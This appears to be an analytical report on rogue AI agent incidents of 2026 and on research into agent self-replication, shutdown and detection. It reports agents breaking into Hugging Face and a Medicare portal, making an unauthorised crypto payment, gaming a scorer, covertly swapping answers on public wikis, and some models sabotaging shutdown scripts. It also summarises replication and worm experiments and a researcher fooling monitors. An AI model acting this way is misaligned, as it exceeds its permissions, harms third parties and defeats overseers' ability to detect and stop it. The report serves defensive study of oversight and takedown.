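Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sorted its security alerts. It removed the intruders, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know which model had carried it out. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

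OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read hundreds of stored credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. The companies connected their findings within a day of OpenAI's alert, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

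A different step failed each time. In May people saw the activity, but the information did not reach those who would later need it. In June responders saw the activity, traced it and decided not to act. On 5 July they acted against the damage to the service but let the agents resume. Hugging Face recognised an AI attack and drove it out of its own systems, but could not trace it to its source. The decision to stop the runs came 54 days after the sighting in late May and 22 days after responders had traced the activity to a particular test.

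OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong four times, and only the last led to a shutdown. If each sighting had an independent one-in-four chance of stopping an agent, the agent would have a 32% chance of still being active after four sightings. A single incident is far too little evidence for a general figure of one in four, but it shows that one sighting isn't always enough to stop an agent.

The attack on Hugging Face had also mostly ended before OpenAI noticed it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish, and that the number of messages fell sharply towards the end of 13 July.

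Since then, OpenAI has had automated monitors read the written reasoning of many more of its agents, and it aims to notify staff of anything worrying within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI calculates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but they would not help against a copy running on somebody else's computer.

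### Why these agents were easy to stop

The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to survive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Most agents already had the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, from weights that OpenAI held. Ending a run stopped every agent in it, and the company needed no court order or outside help to end one. Acting against a rogue lineage would be harder for anyone, so the 22-day delay is more troubling than it would be if legal or technical obstacles had caused it.

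Even here, complete shutdown took longer than the first decision to act. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away its weights. On 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic. If a company needs ten days to find every running version of a model on its own premises, investigators should be slow to conclude that they have found every copy of an agent spread across several hosting companies.

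Stopping one group of agents also didn't remove everything the group had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. A later lineage could similarly use what was left by one that had died out, even if it wasn't descended from it.

The agents were harder to catch than a rogue agent might be because they were taking a hacking test, which gave their suspicious network activity an innocent explanation. A hosting company that saw a customer's machine attacking others would have less reason to hesitate. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated scorers, and an agent that was trying to hide from people would presumably be harder to notice. The incident is therefore better evidence about whether people recognise and act on suspicious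 activity they see than about how often they would see it.

### A wiki, a Medicare portal and other late discoveries

Other OpenAI agents, in a separate set of tasks, used a nearly dormant German programming wiki to swap answers. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates their first posts to 24 May. The site's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, about 100 a day at the busiest. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and created backup pages in response to the deletions.

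The moderator noticed the activity within nine days, much sooner than anyone else, but had no control over the computers running the agents. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. It might have done so because somebody had noticed the wiki, or because the work had finished.

Independent researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The speed of the edits and their focus on technical test questions suggested AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, and server logs pointed to a cloud service that the company sometimes uses. People at OpenAI had already known about the wiki for weeks. The company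 said it hadn't disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already made public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

Within hours of the researchers publishing their findings, another researcher had set an AI agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers soon identified likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes one of them, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. Old records like these can expose a hidden agent. On most of the new sites, however, the volunteers could not tell who was running the agents, even though they could read what the agents had posted.

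The breach of an Australian government website took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

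The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but its warning still took more than a week to reach the top of the government, even though the company was cooperative and had already worked out the facts.

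*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had come across and had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before they noticed | Delay before outsiders knew the source |
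|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | 5 days at most | 9 days |
| German wiki | The site's moderator | 9 days | About 3 months |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | 83 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | OpenAI | More than 2 months | Nearly 16 weeks |

The people whose systems the agents were using noticed within days but could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI could identify its agents from stored records, but took months to check them. The same is probably true of Anthropic, which found its incidents by reviewing old evaluation runs. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from a testing environment. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model took two unapproved actions, one involving a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.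 OpenAI notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which may have contributed.

The Medicare breach and the unauthorised payment were discovered because OpenAI had kept transcripts of what its agents did. Nobody would have such transcripts for a rogue agent, so finding it would depend on victims, hosts and payment firms.

METR's list of known cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on what companies publish, and includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or uncaught.

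### Who can switch a copy off

Once an agent is running outside its developer's systems, only someone with power over its machines, money or network connections can stop it. The company that rents out the machines can usually act fastest. Its contract normally lets it suspend an account for fraud, abuse or false details without a court's permission. The agent couldn't sue over a closed account, because it isn't a legal person.

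The hard part for a hosting company is deciding to act, because running an AI model is legal and thousands of ordinary customers do it. A company that closed accounts on slight suspicion would mostly harm those customers and lose their business. It is more likely to act on a complaint about an attack, or on evidence that the customer's name is false, than on a theory that no human is in charge. Closing an account also leaves any copies on other companies' machines running.

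Police can compel an unwilling host to act, but they usually need a court order and evidence of a crime. An agent that funds itself by theft leaves much more evidence than one that does honest freelance work under an invented name, although obtaining an account by deception may itself be an offence.

Some legal powers designed for botnets would help against copies on hacked machines. Since 2016, a US federal rule has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers across many districts. Investigators might previously have needed a separate warrant for each one. The rule was not written for machines that an agent rents, and it doesn't give American courts authority over computers abroad.

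Investigators have to ask another government for computer records outside their own jurisdiction. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime with about 80 member countries, lets one member ask another to preserve records quickly, and requires each to keep a contact point open day and night. Russia and China are not members. Preserving a record is much faster than obtaining it. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. In ten months, a lineage of AI copies growing by 5% a week would become more than eight times as large.

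Urgent cases can move much faster, and the operations against Emotet and Sality show that police in several countries can act together. Both operations followed long preparation, and their targets stayed much the same while investigators worked. An agent that moved every few weeks would force investigators to repeat part of that work.

If a host's government refuses to help, payment companies can still freeze the copy's accounts, customers can stop buying from it, and network operators can block traffic to its machine. The copy would keep running at first, but it would lose the income that pays for its processors. This is slower and less certain than switching off the machine, and it fails if the copy has savings or gets its computing power for free.

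### Identity checks for cloud customers

Cloud companies are under much less legal pressure than banks to identify their customers. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a general rule that would require American providers to identify their foreign customers and keep details such as their addresses and means of payment. It had not adopted the rule by March 2025.

The 2026 US measures are narrower because they are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips. How closely a provider checks a new customer therefore still depends largely on the provider, the customer's country and the chips the customer wants.

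A general rule would make tracing easier, because investigators could search for other accounts under the same name. It could also let a host skip the hardest step, which is working out that an AI agent is behind an account, because the host could close the account if the customer's identity proved false. If this gave the agent in the first example an additional, independent 2% chance of shutdown each week, its chance of lasting a year would fall from 15% to 5%.

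The rule would have gaps. An agent could hire someone to open an account, or trick them into it, much as the North Korean IT workers that Mandiant investigated use other people's identities to get jobs. Copies on hacked machines have no account of their own to check. Providers in countries without such a rule would still accept customers that American companies had turned away, though they may have fewer of the processors a large model needs. Identity checks would therefore work best against agents that need many new accounts, and an agent that had kept one account for years might never have to pass another check.

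### Weights that anyone can download

After the July incident, OpenAI moved the model's weights into restricted storage and deleted the copies it found elsewhere on its systems. It could do this because it had never released them. A company that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and change the licence for future users, but the files people already have will keep working. There is no complete register of who holds them, and the company can't disable them remotely. A court could order holders to delete their files, but only those it could identify.

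An AI's weights stored on a disk do nothing until they are loaded onto processors with enough memory, which somebody owns and supplies with electricity. That owner can stop the running copy whether its weights were stolen, leaked or free to download. Stopping every running copy would end the lineage, even if thousands of sets of the same files remained on other people's computers.

Someone could still start a new lineage from the same weights. Locking away the weights after an incident, as OpenAI did, prevents this only if no one else has a copy.

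Public weights also make tracing harder. When Hugging Face published its account, it could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or a model with public weights. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, so OpenAI had matching records and could end the runs. If someone had been running a public model on rented machines, Hugging Face's investigators would have had to work through hosting companies and the police.

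Defenders can also download the same model and study it before any incident. They may learn to recognise its behaviour without capturing a copy, although this knowledge would be less useful against an agent that had retrained itself. Public models also helped Hugging Face with its own investigation. Commercial models refused to process the records of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

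In August 2026 OpenAI predicted that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Restricting access to the weights would not stop an agent built on an open model, so its survival would depend on how quickly the owners of its machines recognised what they were hosting and agreed to switch it off.

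## What tests of AI agents have and have not measured

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether AI agents can copy themselves. We know a good deal about how agents start replicating, and they have become much better at it. But none of the main tests kept copies running for weeks while people tried to find them and shut them down, so we know very little about how long they would last.

### Breaking into a machine and copying across

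In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each run gave an agent one machine and the address of another. The agent had to break into the second machine, copy a language model and its scaffolding onto it, and get the new copy to answer questions. The success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

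Most of the improvement was in copying the model's files. Opus 4 could already break into the target in nearly every run, but it copied the files across in only 8 of 36.

The Claude agents copied Qwen3.5-122B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its own attempts at the task. An agent that replicated this way would have much less capable descendants, and those descendants would have to replace any copies lost later.

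Starting from a single instruction, a smaller Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

Palisade had prepared every target. Each had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and held login details that a real web application would rarely expose. None had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use, and nobody was looking for the copies. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with both an exploitable flaw and powerful enough processors.

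The study also notes that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. This is a good reason to expect an agent to start replicating before anyone notices, but it isn't evidence of how long the copies would last after that.

### Component skills and copying on request

RepliBench, a test suite from the UK AI Security Institute, tests replication with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources and model weights, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them there for long periods. In the first results, from 2025, five leading models could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up lasting deployments.

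The institute ran the tasks in a sealed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment firms where possible. It designed the tasks mainly to show what models can't do. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

The scoring also suits some requirements better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would score about 50%. This scoring is reasonable for a one-off step, which an agent can often retry, but it would be badly misleading for hiding, where a single failure can be final.

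Palisade's study cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although no model tried to replicate without prompting. The institute describes several of the underlying abilities as improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, from March 2025, researchers at Fudan University tested the whole process at once. They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto another device, gave them access to it, and ran ten trials of each. Eleven of the systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

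The "devices" were isolated software environments on one physical server. A trial ended when the system reported that it had finished or when it reached the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models. In another scenario, the researchers told systems to avoid termination while working, and some succeeded. But evading a shutdown command during a short trial is far easier than evading people who have months to search.

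### Agents whose services keep shrinking

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would make copies without being told to. They gave 21 models the job of running an online service, with ten trials in each of two situations. In the first, demand rose until the service slowed down. In the second, an automated process kept reducing the number of running copies. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards what the paper calls uncontrolled replication.

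"Uncontrolled" here means that an agent made more copies than the task needed. The agents had permission to add copies, and the experimenters could have deleted them at any time. The commercial models' copies were also incomplete, because the models themselves still ran on their developers' servers.

How often a model made too many copies of itself depended heavily on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so when demand rose, but did in 90% of trials when its service was shrinking. Qwen2.5-72B did so in every trial when demand rose, but never when its service was shrinking. A model's record in one test is therefore a poor guide to how often it would replicate in other situations.

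Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat of shutdown can make agents replicate despite an instruction not to use extra resources, but they ran only ten trials per model. Of the four models they tested for this, only OpenAI's o4-mini replicated more often under the threat, going from two trials in ten to three.

The second situation reappears in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, with the same 21 models and almost the same results, so the two publications count as one experiment. To succeed, an agent had to realise that adding copies to the shrinking service was futile and set up a separate service, which the automated process would not affect. Eighteen models launched at least one new copy, but only seven set up a separate service. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in seven trials out of ten. Qwen2.5-72B launched copies in eight trials but always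 put them in the shrinking service.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to pitting replacement against takedown, but the takedown was very weak. The automated process shut down only the original service and never searched for others. One agent reused the old service's name for its new one and added "backup" to the end, so anyone who had looked at a list of services would have found it.

There are far more data on whether models resist being switched off. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a study with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time. Some models sabotaged the script that would have stopped them, but they could do this only because they had access to it. When a hosting company closes an account, it uses controls that the customer can't change.

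### A week without defenders

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these tests, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm that uses an openly available language model to choose its attacks, released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, and left it alone for seven days each time. It spread to an average of 20 machines, through about five generations of copies, and slowed down as the easy targets ran out.

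The worm survived all 15 weeks, but almost any program would have, because nobody was trying to remove it. Every machine had at least one flaw, and none had software to detect or block an attack. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether it could persist against active defenders.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies can take over from lost ones and reinfect cleaned machines. Their main experiment did not test this. To save processors, all the copies did their reasoning on a shared pool of machines, and switching off that pool would have stopped every copy's reasoning. In a separate experiment, the worm set up a working model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The copies still shared information about targets and stolen passwords,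 which could lead investigators from one copy to the rest.

### Two judgements from early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged how well agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have hidden inside those companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarised the findings in June, it was plausible that the agents were able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents operating on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

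METR drew on benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, known incidents and confidential information from AI companies, and found agents much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering. An agent can therefore be very good at copying itself but bad at hiding.

METR's judgement concerns a company searching its own computers, where an agent is easiest to catch. An agent that METR expected to lose against a determined developer could still last for some time on the open internet, where no single observer has all the evidence. Even a developer may be slow to make a determined effort, as OpenAI was before it stopped its agents in July 2026.

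METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its assessment predates the message exchange that OpenAI's agents began in May, the release of GPT-5.6 Sol (which METR tested in June), and the attack on Hugging Face. By December 2026 the assessment was nearly nine months old. Success in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% over about the same length of time, between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Stealth may not have improved as fast as copying, but METR's finding is no longer a reliable description of the best agents.

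The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 was more reassuring. It found that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that the gap between these demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". Some of its evidence was already old, including a chart of replication skills that shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The report also predates GPT-5.4, Palisade's study, the worm experiment and the incidents of summer 2026.

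The report also stated that agents reliably fail on longer tasks. That is out of date, since METR found that agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. The gap between what agents can do and what copying themselves requires has therefore narrowed a great deal. It is unknown whether agents have also become better at withstanding a determined shutdown, because the newer experiments had no defenders.

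Two later reviews add little on this point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) repeats the International AI Safety Report's statement that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) calls loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial settings, and does not mean that the probability is low. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

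### How much observation would be enough

Short tests work well for one-off steps. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which puts its true success rate on that task between about 65% and 90%. If each run took an hour, the runs totaled about a fifth of a week.

The same amount of running time would tell us almost nothing about hiding, even with people searching. Suppose that several agents hide from active searchers, that every detection ends the agent concerned, and that the weekly hazard is h. An agent-week is one agent hiding for one week. The chance that n agent-weeks pass without a detection is (1 − h)^n. The 95% upper bound on the hazard is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

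(1 − h)^n = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no detections in 60 agent-weeks, the upper bound is about 3/60, or 5% a week. At that rate, an agent would have only a 7% chance of lasting a year.

| Agent-weeks without a detection | Highest weekly hazard still plausible | Lowest one-year survival still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 0.003% |
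| 60 | 5% | 7% |
| 300 | 1% | 59% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 93% |

If agents ran for a total of 60 agent-weeks without being detected, an agent's chance of lasting a year could still be anywhere from 7% to nearly 100%. Lowering the upper bound on the weekly risk of detection to 1% would take 300 agent-weeks without a detection. Lowering it to 0.13%, the weekly risk that gives an agent even odds of lasting ten years, would take about 2,250 agent-weeks, or 43 years of running time. Palisade's more than 1,000 runs would total about six weeks if each lasted an hour, and nobody was searching for the agents during any of them.

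A test in which searchers found some agents would also need to be large. With three detections in 60 agent-weeks, the estimated weekly chance of detection is 5%, but the plausible range is about 1% to 15%. An agent's chance of lasting a year could then be anywhere from below 0.1% to 58%. With 30 detections in 600 agent-weeks, the range for one-year survival narrows to between about 2% and 17%.

These calculations assume that the hazard is constant and that the agents are independent. If both were true, 60 agents hiding for a week would provide as much information as one agent hiding for 60 weeks. In practice, researchers couldn't learn from the one-week test how the hazard changes later, or from the single agent how much agents differ. Sixty copies hiding from the same monitoring software would also provide much less evidence than 60 independent trials, because a blind spot in the software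 would protect them all.

### What a useful test would record

A useful test would need defenders who try to find the agent and can stop it. The agent would also have to keep earning money, paying for machines and replacing lost copies, because an idle copy is easy to overlook.

The most important measurement is how long each agent ran before someone found it or the test ended. Statisticians call the undetected runs censored, because any detection would have come after observation stopped. Suppose ten agents hide for up to four weeks, and searchers find two after one week, two more after two weeks, and none of the other six. The agents ran for a total of 30 agent-weeks with four detections, so the estimated hazard of detection is 13% a week. If it stayed constant, an agent would have less than a 0.1% chance of lasting a year. Leaving out the six undetected agents would raise the estimated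 hazard to 67% a week, while treating them as permanently hidden would put long-term survival at 60%.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 safety evaluations of AI agents and found none that reported everything needed to estimate how the risk of a forbidden action builds up over repeated attempts. In 79 of them, the published results did not separate agents that failed from agents that ran out of time or attempts. The evaluations mostly concern agents that exceed their permissions, but a test of whether agents can evade detection would be unusable if it had the same flaw.

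Of the 102 evaluations, 90 also did not state whether the agent knew when the test would end. An agent that expects to hide for only a week might lie low until the week is over, or take risks it would avoid over a year. Bouke points out that results from such a test may be accurate for its length but not for a longer one.

Detection times also need an independent check. Guan and colleagues inspected each machine separately because the worm could rewrite its code, which made its logs unreliable. In a test of hiding, the organisers would have to know where every copy was without telling the defenders. They should also run some trials with no rogue agent and plenty of legitimate AI activity. Otherwise defenders could score well by treating everything as suspicious, which would be impractical for a real hosting company.

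The organisers could learn more by recording, for each detection, whether the defenders recognised what they had seen, how long they took to trace and stop the agent, and how many other copies they found as a result. That count would provide the first estimate of how often one discovery exposes a whole lineage.

Palisade estimates that a processor able to run its smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so the computing power for 300 agent-weeks would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. Paying skilled defenders for several months would probably cost more. Realism is a harder problem than cost, because nobody could responsibly release a replicating agent onto the internet, and a simulated hosting company may be more or less alert than a real one.

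As a partial substitute for testing an agent, METR had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and try to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming. A rogue copy on a rented machine would not be under such monitoring.
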